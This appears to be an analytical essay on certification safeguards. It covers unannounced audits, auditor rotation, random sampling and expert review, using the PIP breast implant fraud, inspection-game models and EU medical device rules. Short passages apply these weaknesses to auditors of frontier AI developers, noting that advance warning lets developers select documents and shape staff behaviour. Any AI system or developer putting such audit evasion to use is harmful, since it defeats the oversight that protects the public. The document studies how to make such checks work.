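# Unannounced audits, auditor rotation, random sample testing and expert scrutiny as safeguards on certification

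## Why certification needs safeguards

Certification is a check by an outside body that a product, or a company's accounts, meets the rules that apply to it. Governments generally authorise private firms to do this work, and the company being checked usually chooses and pays the firm. After a certifier has passed a dangerous product or false accounts, lawmakers tend to turn to the same few safeguards: unannounced audits, mandatory auditor rotation, tests on randomly drawn samples, and a second opinion from independent experts on the riskiest cases.

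### How a product gets its CE marking

Under EU law, a notified body is an organisation, usually private and paid by the manufacturer, that a member state has authorised to certify products before sale. It follows a procedure called conformity assessment. A product that passes may carry the CE marking, which gives it access to the whole EU market.

Medical devices illustrate this arrangement. A 1993 directive governed most of them until two regulations adopted in 2017 began to replace the older rules. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), from the French health products agency Afssaps, describes the procedure under the directive. The maker could commission any notified body in Europe, including one outside its own country. The body's auditors examined the quality management system at the factory, meaning the maker's documented procedures for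 designing, producing and monitoring its products. The body also reviewed the technical documentation, the file in which a maker shows that a product meets the requirements. It reviewed the complete design file for devices in the highest risk class, but only parts of it for the middle classes.

If both were in order, the notified body issued its certificates and the maker itself declared the product compliant. The notified body then carried out surveillance audits, generally once a year, to check that the maker still followed the approved system. The maker had to tell the notified body in advance about any change to the product, including changes to raw materials.

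The state had a limited role. A national authority appointed the notified body and was notified of the certificates it issued, suspended or withdrew, but did not automatically receive the audit reports. The authority could also inspect factories itself, but in 2009 the French authority, Afssaps, had the equivalent of five full-time device inspectors for a market with several thousand manufacturers and distributors.

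The certificate rested mostly on documents and procedures that the maker wrote and on visits it could prepare for. This does not hurt an honest company, but it is a problem when the factory makes a different product from the one described in the file.

### The PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in southern France in 1991. The company chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in October 1997. The technical file for PIP's silicone implants named a single filling, a medical gel from the supplier NuSil, but most of the implants held a gel that PIP mixed itself, without a written procedure. At least 90 per cent of this gel was an industrial silicone oil, and the rest was a second oil and a small amount of a compound used to protect electronic components. These materials were not for medical use. According to Reuters'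 *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018), PIP was passing off low-grade silicone as a much more expensive medical product.

Accounts differ on when this began. Criminal investigators dated it from October 2002, but Mas said in March 2010 that he had "always used" PIP gel in his smooth and textured implants.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP thirteen times between October 1996 and January 2010. It found the quality system compliant at each of the six audits after October 2002. The last audit ended on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before French inspectors found the fraud. A commercial court later observed that the certifier had told PIP's management in advance when it was coming, had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis, and had never visited NuSil. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, records these remarks in *Pourvoi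 n° 21-14.843* (2023).

A mixture of incident reports and luck brought the inspectors in. Surgeons sent Afssaps 8 reports about PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. But the rupture rate that the agency calculated from these reports stayed within the range of other brands until the end of 2009, largely because surgeons reported so little. After the scandal broke, the agency received reports of 151 incidents that had happened before it. In November 2009, an expert forwarded photographs from an informant that showed containers of a raw material that did not come from NuSil. One label carried PIP's name and town. The agency summoned the company and asked for its supply records. The papers it received mentioned only NuSil gel, but the agency noticed that some details did not match and decided to inspect.

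The agency gave PIP five days' notice because its inspection division did not yet suspect fraud and saw no reason to arrive unannounced. On 15 March 2010, the day before the visit, the inspector received a photograph of containers of Silop, the trade name of one of the industrial oils. He and a colleague found the fraud on 17 March, the second day of the visit. The agency suspended sales on 29 March.

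By then PIP had sold silicone implants in 71 countries. More than 400,000 women had received them, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. The gel was an irritant and the implants tended to rupture early. In December 2011 the French government advised surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms.

### What a different check would have shown

The purchasing records were the clearest evidence. PIP's orders of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none while making about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. If a medium-sized implant holds around 300 grams of gel, that output needed about six tonnes. TÜV Rheinland's auditors were in the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004 and looked at the purchasing department. Several TÜV Rheinland staff told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among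 the first steps of a surveillance audit.

TÜV Rheinland answered that the comparison was much harder than it looks in hindsight. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of materials, some also from NuSil, separate the silicone implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. In its view, nobody does this without a reason for suspicion. The company's statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that a notified body's task was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products". The criminal courts did treat TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

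The objection that the manufacturer could have been using old stock has some force for a year in which gel orders were merely low, but little for 2004, when there were none. A year of production from old stock would have required a store of gel large enough for any visitor to see. An auditor who found neither orders nor stock would have known within the hour that old stock could not explain the production.

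The law partly protected TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The Cour de cassation applied this in May 2023 and found that the gap between gel and implants was such evidence and justified an unannounced visit. It quashed parts of the appeal rulings on other points, including a finding that the certifier was liable from April 2001, which was earlier than the date the appeal judges had accepted for the fraud. The lawyers Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or for-cause inspections.

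It is less certain that a surprise visit alone would have exposed PIP. Appeal judges in Paris thought it would have, but Afssaps did not think this evident, given how well PIP had organised the fraud. The agency had an interest in taking that view, since it had not inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010, but its own record lends the view some support. French inspectors spent two days at the plant in June 2001 and found only NuSil gel as filling. They did find one batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of the gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and promised tighter quality control, and the agency's final report recorded the matter as resolved. By Mas's account of his smooth and textured implants, the fraud was already under way and the inspectors missed it, but the criminal investigators dated its start later. In 2010 the industrial materials were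 still on site after five days' warning, and an inspector who had seen a photograph of the containers needed two days to find them. Knowing what to look for probably mattered more than surprise, though surprise would still have denied PIP the chance to tidy up before each of TÜV Rheinland's visits.

A laboratory could have exposed PIP's cheating by testing a single implant, provided that implant did not contain genuine NuSil gel. Size-exclusion chromatography, which sorts molecules by size, distinguishes NuSil gel from both of the recipes that PIP used. But Mas said that his micro-textured, asymmetrical and anatomical models did contain NuSil gel, so if PIP could choose the sample, it could have sent a genuine one. Something like this may have happened. In June 2001 the agency wrote to PIP asking for five silicone implants to test, and in April 2003 the agency's laboratory concluded that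 the samples contained only NuSil gel. The test could not show whether PIP had picked genuine implants or had not yet begun to cheat.

### Which safeguard answers which weakness

An unannounced audit is a visit by the certifier to a maker or its key supplier without prior notice, so that they have no time to prepare. It differs from a for-cause audit, which responds to a specific suspicion and may be announced, as the French inspection of March 2010 was. A certifier can make an unannounced visit even to a factory it has no reason to doubt.

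Auditor rotation addresses the familiarity that can develop between auditors and their clients. In a second ruling of the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation held TÜV Rheinland's French affiliate liable because its auditors had played down the deviations they found, recommended keeping the certificate, and grown steadily closer to PIP. Under audit firm rotation, a company must change its audit firm after a fixed number of years. Partner rotation is milder and requires a change only in the person who leads the audit. Firm rotation also reduces the financial incentive to please the client, because the firm must leave anyway. Audit firms still depend on their clients for fees, however, since the client pays the next firm too. The evidence on rotation comes mainly from financial auditing, where accounting frauds such as those at Enron and Parmalat kept the idea under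 debate.

In random sample testing, the tester draws items by chance from production, stock or the market, so the maker can't choose which ones are tested. A related weakness is that a maker that knows the test can prepare the product for it. The diesel emissions scandal showed this, when cars that had passed official laboratory tests polluted far more on the road.

The remaining weak point is the certifier's own judgement, which nobody reviewed in the PIP case. TÜV Rheinland approved the design of the silicone implants in March 2004 and again in May 2009. Under a scrutiny procedure, independent experts would review such an assessment before the certificate is issued. This would probably not have helped with PIP, because the experts would have read a file about NuSil gel. Scrutiny is better suited to cases where the file is honest but the evidence in it is thin. The European Commission's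 *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists PIP beside certain metal-on-metal hip joints and surgical meshes as cases behind the 2017 reform. It includes too little clinical data and too little scientific expertise among the causes, both of which an expert can detect by reading the file.

Two newer kinds of certifier are open to the same weaknesses. AI notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, meaning those in the categories subject to the EU AI Act's main safety requirements. Where the Act requires a notified body, that body examines a quality management system and technical documentation, much as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP.

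A frontier AI auditor is an outside body that uses non-public information to check the safety and security claims of a developer of the most capable AI models. If the developer selects the auditor, pays it and decides what it may see, all four weaknesses can recur.

### Three tests for a safeguard

A safeguard can justify its cost by detecting violations that ordinary audits miss or by deterring makers from committing violations. Either way, certifiers have to carry it out as written.

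Detection is the easiest of the three to measure, but also to misread. For-cause visits go to companies already under suspicion, so they will show a high rate of findings whatever the quality of the inspection. A check across a whole industry is more informative. After the PIP case, Afssaps inspected the other makers and distributors of silicone implants sold in France. Of six manufacturers, two received formal notices to comply, and a third faced a draft enforcement decision over major changes it had not reported to its notified body. The inspections found no other case like PIP, but half of the manufacturers had problems serious enough for the authorities to act.

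Deterrence is harder to establish, because a violation that never happens leaves no record. A fall in the number of findings may mean that makers have become more careful, or that inspectors have become more cautious about reporting violations. Telling the two apart requires comparing makers who face the check with similar makers who do not, and regulators rarely design their rules to allow this.

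The last test is whether anyone carries out the safeguard. The 1993 directive already allowed notified bodies to visit without notice and to test products when they did, but TÜV Rheinland did neither at PIP. Twenty years after the directive, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) still noted an "absence of established practice for unannounced audits".

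## How often a check must come, and how many samples it must take

A rule that requires random tests or surprise visits has to specify how many. The number of tests follows from elementary probability, while the number of visits also depends on how much a firm stands to gain by cheating and how well it can predict inspections.

### How many samples

Suppose that a share p of a factory's products is bad, and that a test recognises a bad product with probability s. One test on a randomly drawn product then finds a fault with probability ps and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the draws are independent, n tests all find nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad product is

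1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

To reach a chosen confidence c, the tester needs n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − ps) tests, rounded up. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* uses a formula of this form to work out how many samples to take on a farm with suspected foot-and-mouth disease.

Suppose first that the test is perfect (s = 1). If three quarters of the output is bad, one test finds a bad product 75 per cent of the time, and two tests do so 94 per cent of the time. A factory that puts the wrong material into most of its products is therefore unlikely to pass even a handful of random tests. If only 1 per cent of the output is bad, a hundred tests still miss it more than a third of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad product takes 299 tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule of thumb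 that matches this result. If they have seen no complication in n operations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which for 299 operations is almost exactly 1 per cent.

If 1 per cent or more of a factory's products were bad, 299 tests would all come back clean at most one time in twenty. A clean run therefore doesn't prove that the factory has no bad products. Certainty would take a perfect test of every unit, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out for animal disease. If a laboratory has to cut an implant open to test it, testing every unit would leave none to sell.

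The formula also assumes that the tester draws at random. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws. If the maker chooses the samples, p is the share of bad products among those it sends, which it can reduce to zero. If PIP had chosen the implants, the French agency would have learned no more from 500 than from five. The draws must also be independent, since 299 implants from one batch are mostly evidence about that batch. Finally, sampling requires units to draw, which clearly exist for implants but less clearly for an AI model.

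Real tests also miss things. The formulas for detecting a disease in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for this. A test that detects only half of the bad products doubles the number of tests needed in the 1 per cent case, to 598. If the test measures the wrong thing, s is zero and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every n. A laboratory that checked only the size and weight of PIP's implants could have tested the whole year's production without finding the industrial oil. With the diesel cars, p was 1 for an affected model but s was zero in the official test, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. A regulator should check whether the test can detect the fraud before asking for a larger sample.

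### When cheating stops paying

Now let a certifier visit a firm in any given year with probability q, and let a visit expose cheating with probability d. The firm's yearly risk of exposure is qd. Cheating earns it a gain g, which it forfeits if the auditor catches it. It then also suffers a penalty L, which includes fines, compensation and the sales it loses with its certificate. On average, a year of cheating brings the firm

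(1 − qd)g − qdL

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which is the case when

qd ≥ g / (g + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that is tempted to break an arms control treaty.

If the certifier makes a surprise visit one year in five and each visit exposes half of all cheats, then q = 0.2, d = 0.5 and qd = 0.1. The penalty must then be at least nine times the gain. A manufacturer that saves €1 million a year by using a cheaper material would have to lose at least €9 million if caught, on top of the saving. If it could keep the saving after the auditor caught it, the penalty would have to be at least ten times the gain.

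Penalties of this size are hard to impose on a small company, which can't lose more than it owns. Once L has reached that ceiling, only more visits or better ones can deter the firm further. With a penalty of three times the gain, for example, the yearly risk of exposure has to be 25 per cent. The condition is stricter than necessary for the many managers who would not cheat even if it paid. But the condition depends on what the firm believes about q and d, and in PIP's day a manufacturer had good reason to believe that the chance of a surprise visit was near zero.

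Advance notice lowers d, the chance that an audit exposes the fraud. If each of PIP's six announced audits after October 2002 had independently had an even chance of exposing the fraud, the probability of all six missing it would have been 1 in 64. Each audit's chance was probably far lower than even. The audits were also hardly independent, since auditors who follow the same routine each time tend to miss the same things, so the later ones added little.

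How much advance notice weakens an audit depends on which evidence the firm can hide before the auditor arrives. Containers of industrial oil can leave the site in an afternoon. Missing orders for medical gel are much harder to conceal from an auditor who asks the supplier for its sales records, so that check works almost as well when the factory knows the auditor is coming. If notice lets a firm hide the evidence four times out of five, d, the chance that a visit detects the fraud, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The certifier then has to visit every year to deter fraud as much as a surprise visit one year in five would.

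Even a few hours' warning measurably reduces the number of violations an inspector finds. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) studied food businesses in Los Angeles County that share a building, such as the outlets in a food court. All the inspections were officially unannounced, but when an inspector checked several businesses in a building on the same day, the later ones could see the visit coming. Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind, when a business was the only one inspected that day than when the same business shared the day with others. These figures understate the effect of surprise, because the first business inspected on a shared day has no warning either. With a longer warning, developers of AI systems could also select documents and influence how staff behave, according to *Embedded Assessments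 for Frontier AI* (2026).

### A quota or a fresh draw each year

A quota of one surprise visit in every five-year cycle requires the same number of visits on average as a 20 per cent chance of a visit each year, but the incentives differ. If the certifier picks the year of the quota visit by lot, a firm that has not yet been visited can work out its risk as the cycle goes on. The table keeps d at 0.5.

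| Year of the cycle | Chance of a visit under the quota, if none has come yet | Penalty needed to deter | Chance under yearly draws | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9g | 20% | 9g |
| 2 | 25% | 7g | 20% | 9g |
| 3 | 33% | 5g | 20% | 9g |
| 4 | 50% | 3g | 20% | 9g |
| 5 | 100% | 1g | 20% | 9g |
| Any year after the visit | 0% | no penalty is enough | 20% | 9g |

The bottom row is the problem because a firm visited in year one knows it will not be visited again for four years. Averaged over the possible years for the visit, a firm has two such safe years out of five. Independent yearly draws never create a safe period, because a visit one year does not change the chance of a visit the next.

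Random draws spread visits unevenly across firms. With yearly draws at 20 per cent, about a third of firms get no visit in five years and a tenth get none in ten. A regulator may find that hard to defend if an unvisited firm turns out to be dangerous. It can guarantee a visit in the fifth year to any firm that has gone four years without one, while keeping every other firm in the draw. This requires about 50 per cent more visits. EU rules on medical devices set minimum frequencies, which allow such a scheme, but a certifier that treats the minimum as its target ends up with the quota.

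American nursing homes show how firms respond to a predictable gap between inspections. State agencies inspect them without notice about once a year, but 74 per cent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, combined the inspection dates with daily payroll records and patient data. They found that homes put in less effort for about 35 weeks after an inspection, when another was unlikely. Staffing and care improved as the next inspection became likely. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low, and the mix of patients did not explain this. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, likewise found that nearly all the improvements homes make for an inspection disappear as soon as it ends.

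Gandhi and colleagues then simulated inspections at unpredictable times. The same number of inspections would save about 10 per cent more lives than the present system does, as many as that system would save with 10 per cent more inspections. No state has tried this, and the gain is useful but not dramatic. Nursing homes are also an imperfect comparison for fraud, because neglect can develop gradually, whereas someone has to decide to buy the wrong gel. More frequent visits alone do not solve the problem of predictability. In a field experiment with fish vendors, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found hiding about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable.

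Some predictability may be useful. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) separates two purposes of an inspection. A regulator that mainly wants firms to make an effort should inspect at random, at a constant rate. If it mainly wants to know how good they are, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because a second inspection soon after the first teaches it little. When both purposes matter, the best policy in the paper's model gives each firm a fixed period without inspections after each one, then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

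Firms in the model still have an incentive to maintain quality during the inspection holiday because quality is persistent, so a firm that neglects it now may still have poor quality when the inspector returns. That assumption is plausible for factory upkeep but less so for a recipe that a maker can change from one batch to the next. The holiday should be short or absent where that kind of cheating is the concern.

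### The inspection game

So far the inspector has followed a fixed rule, but real inspectors also respond to incentives. Game theorists have studied the resulting contest since the 1960s, when Dresher and others worked on arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental control.

The simplest version has one regulator, one firm and one year. The figures are invented. An inspection costs the regulator 1 and, for simplicity, always exposes cheating. The firm gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if the regulator catches it.

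| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, firm 0 | Regulator −10, firm −4 |
| Regulator stays away | Regulator 0, firm 0 | Regulator −50, firm +1 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. The regulator would not inspect a firm that always complied, so the firm would start cheating, and it would always inspect a firm that always cheated, so the firm would start complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random. The regulator inspects with probability 1/5, again g/(g + L), which makes the firm indifferent between complying and cheating. The firm cheats with probability 1/41, which makes the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The regulator's average loss for the year is about 1.2.

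Avenhaus applies this kind of game to ticket inspection in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. The equilibrium share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's figures roughly fitted this. In equilibrium, the fines would also have covered the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers recognising the inspectors before they could check tickets.

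A regulator can do better by announcing an inspection rate and binding itself to it. If it commits to a rate just above 1/5, which is hardly more than it inspected before, the firm loses by cheating and so complies every time. The regulator then bears only the cost of its inspections, about 0.2 a year instead of 1.2. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves the result for a general class of such games, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to a mixture of caught and uncaught violations. In Avenhaus's ticket game, the transport operator gains nothing from commitment because the fines exactly make up for the lost fares, but nothing makes up for the harm from a dangerous implant in this way.

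A commitment to inspect is hard to keep once it has made every firm comply, because each inspection then looks like a waste of money, and a regulator that may cancel it will be tempted to. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) similarly argues that a regulator that expects truthful reports from firms has no reason to pay to check them afterwards, so the audits have to be enforceable commitments. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability others can verify.

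Von Stengel's main subject is the quota, where an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over several periods. When the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the firm complies as long as any visits remain and cheats once they have run out. With one visit in five years and the firm's payoffs from the table, the best schedule gives each of the first four years a 1/9 chance of the visit and the fifth year a 5/9 chance. The firm then has a 44 per cent chance of at least one year in which it can cheat safely, compared with 80 per cent if all years are equally likely to get the visit. Independent draws with a chance of just over 20 per cent each year would deter the firm in every year, with almost the same number of visits on average.

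All of this assumes that the inspector would rather catch a violation than miss it. That is reasonable for a public authority, but a certifier that depends on the firm's fees may prefer to miss it. If it catches a client, it may lose the contract and have to explain its earlier certificates, whereas a missed violation costs it money only if the fraud comes to light and a court holds it liable. Suppose the client is worth €100,000 to the certifier, and a missed fraud carries a 5 per cent risk of €1 million in damages. Missing the fraud then costs €50,000 on average and catching it costs €100,000, even before the expense of the visit. Unless required to, this certifier would never make a surprise visit, and a firm that knew this would cheat. Delay further weakens the threat of damages. French courts were still ruling on TÜV Rheinland's liability in 2023, thirteen years after inspectors found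 its client's fraud.

One remedy is to make auditors less dependent on any single client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) refers to benchmarks in other fields, typically 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. Another is to stop clients from paying their auditors directly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a randomised trial in which environmental audits became more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designs a contract that rewards the monitor for monitoring, even when the work is costly and nobody else sees what the monitor observes.

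A public authority could also draw the firms and dates itself and send the certifier to them. The certifier would then no longer control q but would still control d. It could turn up on the right day, ask for the usual folders and leave early. Someone else would have to reinspect the factory to find out whether the certifier had looked properly.

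## Unannounced audits of medical device makers in the EU

In the EU, the certifier decides when to audit a device maker unannounced and how thorough the audit will be. Since the PIP breast implant scandal, lawmakers have tried to set minimum standards for these audits. A European Commission Recommendation of September 2013 described how they should work, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory. In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending routine unannounced audits and keeping only those prompted by a suspicion.

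### A surprise audit, step by step

Under the European Commission's Recommendation, the notified body that certifies a maker's devices should visit the maker without notice at least once every three years, at unpredictable times, in addition to the usual initial, surveillance and renewal audits. It should visit more often if the devices are high-risk, if devices of that type are often non-compliant, or if specific information points to a problem.

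The certifier can then choose to visit the maker, a "critical subcontractor", which carries out a process essential for compliance, or a "crucial supplier", which provides a key component or the whole device. Visiting a subcontractor or supplier is useful where most of the manufacturing or testing happens outside the maker's own factory. It also gives the auditors access to records that the maker does not control, such as NuSil's sales of gel to PIP. But a supplier can warn the maker as soon as the auditors arrive, so a certifier that wants to surprise both should visit both on the same day.

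At least two auditors should spend at least a day on site. They take a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, and compare it with the technical documentation. They trace its critical components and materials back to their source and, if necessary, have the device tested. At PIP, they would have asked which batch of gel had gone into a particular implant and where that gel came from. PIP could have forged a paper trail for one implant, but that would have been harder with two auditors waiting than in the weeks before an announced visit.

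Auditors responsible for the quality system also check whether the work under way in the factory that day matches the maker's own documents and the law. They then examine at least two critical processes in more detail, choosing from a list in the Recommendation that includes design control, purchasing, assembly, sterilisation and packaging. One should be a process where something is likely to be wrong, and another should be particularly important for safety.

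The French inspectors who exposed PIP needed two days, even with a photograph to guide them. Two auditors without such a clue, who had to trace a device and examine two processes in one day, could easily have found nothing.

The Recommendation includes the check that would have exposed PIP most directly in its steps for an ordinary quality system audit. If swapping raw materials could be dangerous, the certifier should compare the quantity of approved material that the maker bought or produced with the quantity of finished products. This check does not need to be a surprise, but auditors can also make it during an unannounced visit if they choose purchasing as one of their two processes.

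### What the contract gives away

A private certifier can't enter a factory without the maker's consent, even for an unannounced audit. The European Commission advised certifiers to write that consent into their contracts, and to refuse to sign unless they get access to every critical subcontractor and crucial supplier, however long the supply chain. The other terms solve practical problems, but the maker can also learn from some of them when to expect a visit.

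Visas are one such problem. An auditor who needs a visa may have to show an invitation from the company, which ordinarily names a date. Under the Recommendation, makers, critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers should therefore sign invitations in advance and leave the dates blank for the certifier to fill in. The company then learns nothing from the visa application unless the consulate telephones to confirm the invitation. The application still takes time, so a certifier that receives a tip about a distant factory may be unable to act on it for weeks.

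The maker should also tell the certifier when it will not be producing the certified devices, so that auditors don't arrive to find no production to check. But the maker then knows that a visit is unlikely during those periods. If a small company makes its certified device for ten weeks a year, the auditors will almost certainly come on one of about 50 working days, and the company has little reason to expect them on the other 200. A dishonest company could declare an idle period and use it to produce with the cheaper material. To prevent this, a certifier could visit during some of the declared idle periods, or compare them with the production dates on finished devices.

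The contract should allow the certifier to leave if it can no longer be sure of permanent unannounced access. This threat works only if the certifier is willing to lose the client. It may also not deter a maker that is hiding a serious fraud, since the maker would lose its certifier by turning the auditors away but could lose its business and be prosecuted if it let them in. The national authority would therefore have to learn of a refusal as reliably as it learns of a bad finding.

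The maker pays for the visit, including any devices the certifier buys, the tests, and security for the auditors. It is better for the certifier to bill afterwards, because a maker that paid in advance for a set number of visits would know how many to expect. A harder problem is that makers can choose their certifier from notified bodies across the EU. If surprise visits were optional, a certifier that made many would be more expensive and troublesome than a rival that made few. A compulsory minimum stops certifiers from competing by making fewer visits than that.

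### From advice to a legal minimum

The Recommendation was not binding. It was addressed to the member states and, in its own words, "does not create any new rights and obligations". It relied mainly on the member states' power to designate notified bodies. The European Commission asked member states to consider a body's readiness to make unannounced audits when deciding whether to appoint it, or to renew or withdraw its appointment.

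Section 3.4 of Annex IX to the 2017 Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory. *Cost-savings* (2025), a European Commission staff paper on the reform, describes the rule as requiring at least one unannounced audit in each five-year certification cycle. That minimum is lower than the one the Commission recommended in 2013.

When visits are less frequent, a larger penalty is needed to deter cheating. If a certifier draws a third of its clients at random each year and a visit catches a cheating client half the time, a penalty of five times the gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If it draws only a fifth, the penalty must be nine times the gain. A certifier that counts visits by certification cycle could also visit a factory at the start of one cycle and the end of the next, leaving almost ten years between visits. Still, a binding minimum of one visit every five years may produce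 more visits than advice to make one every three, if certifiers were ignoring the advice.

The Regulation took effect on 26 May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The European Commission's evaluation of the device rules lists onsite audits among the activities that the pandemic affected most. A remote audit is a poor substitute for a surprise visit because an auditor on a video call needs someone at the company to set up the connection and carry the camera. This gives the company time to prepare and lets it choose what to show. Remote checks of purchasing or production records would lose less, especially if the certifier could open the records without asking first.

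The timing also makes it hard to judge the five-year rule. A certificate issued on the day the Regulation took effect completed its first five-year cycle in May 2026. But the European Commission's evaluation covers the period to the end of 2024, with some data from 2025, and the Commission proposed dropping the rule in December 2025. A certifier that left its unannounced visit to the last year of the cycle might not have carried it out before the proposal.

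### What the visits cost

The European Commission's staff paper estimates the cost of the current rule in order to work out what the reform would save. Its model uses industry data from 33 respondents. The table shows the median figures, with the cost of the yearly surveillance audit for comparison.

| Size of maker | Length of the surprise visit | Cost of one visit | Cost per year, at one visit in five years | Cost of one yearly surveillance audit |
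|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 1 auditor, 1 day | €12,215 | €2,443 | €13,750 |
| Medium | 2 auditors, 1.5 days | €36,644 | €7,329 | €37,500 |
| Large | 2 auditors, 2 days | €48,858 | €9,772 | €85,000 |

The visits would cost €628 million over five years, or about €126 million a year, for the 20,555 quality system certificates that the European Commission expects. With lower or higher prices, the yearly figure ranges from €89 million to €179 million. The body of the same paper gives a total of €200 million, probably by mistake, since that figure matches the five-year cost for medium-sized makers alone.

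The model includes only one auditor for a visit to a small maker, although the Recommendation specifies at least two. A second auditor would add about €21 million a year. But the model also multiplies travel costs by the number of auditor-days, so an auditor who stays for a second day appears to be counted as travelling twice. This probably overstates the cost of visits to larger companies.

The cost of unannounced audits also depends on the number of certificates. The European Commission's estimate for surveillance audits uses only 15,375 certificates, with far fewer for medium-sized and large makers. With those numbers, unannounced audits would cost about €79 million a year.

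The model leaves out the maker's own staff time and the disruption to its work, so the full cost is higher. But €126 million is less than 0.1% of the European medical technology market, which the Commission estimates at about €170 billion. The burden is heavier for a small company with one modest product, but even that company pays more than five times as much each year for its announced surveillance audit as for unannounced audits.

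The visits also take up the time of auditors, who are scarce. Under the model's assumptions, auditors spend about 10,300 days a year on site. At 200 working days a year, that is the work of about 50 full-time auditors across the EU, not counting preparation, travel and reports. Even if those tasks tripled the figure, halving the number of visits would free only about 75 auditors.

The cost estimate covers the visits that the law requires. It does not count the visits that notified bodies made or the violations they found, so it does not measure what unannounced audits achieve. Comparing findings from unannounced and announced audits at the same companies would be far more useful, and notified bodies have the reports needed to do so.

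### The case for visiting only on suspicion

The reform responds to wider complaints about the 2017 rules. In October 2024 the European Parliament called for an urgent revision, and nine member states followed with a joint list of priorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists slow and unpredictable certification among the main problems. There were very few notified bodies when the 2017 rules took effect, but by the end of 2025 member states had designated 51 under the Medical Device Regulation and 19 under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers tests on samples such as blood.

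About 90 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. The European Commission says that overly demanding rules may lead them to withdraw devices or delay new ones. Patients can then be worse off even if every device still on the market is safer. This is a serious argument for making certification cheaper, but unannounced audits are only a small part of its cost.

Under the proposal, a certifier would make an unannounced audit only for cause. The European Commission lists possible triggers, such as incident reports, breaches of the rules, the maker's own data on devices in use, and findings by market surveillance authorities. The certifier could also give short notice instead of none. The Commission modelled the savings if 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the visits remained, and the middle case saves €62.7 million a year. These percentages are assumptions, and the real number of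 visits would depend on how readily certifiers suspect their clients.

Other checks would also become rarer. A maker with a good record could have a surveillance audit every two years instead of every year. The European Commission estimates that this would save another €63.5 million a year if 30 per cent of certificates qualified. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and a lighter periodic review would replace recertification. Ending the routine review of sample files after certification would save by far the most, about €1.1 billion a year. Halving the number of surprise visits would save about 6 per cent of that amount.

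The European Commission mainly criticises the current rule for applying equally to every maker, whatever its record. Officials say the audits follow a "fixed schedule" and add little for companies that consistently comply. But the law sets only a minimum frequency, so the certifier can still choose unpredictable dates. A good record is also only as reliable as the checks behind it, and PIP had a good record with TÜV Rheinland.

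If warning signs are reliable, for-cause visits let a certifier catch more violations with the same number of auditors, by moving visits from honest makers to suspicious ones. But the proposal does little to deter makers who are not yet under suspicion. A maker whose fraud produces no warning signs can expect no surprise visit, so no penalty that depends on such a visit will deter it. If certifiers instead visited one maker in ten at random each year, half as many as now, the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain to deter fraud. That is a weak deterrent, but it would reach every maker, and certifiers could still add for-cause visits.

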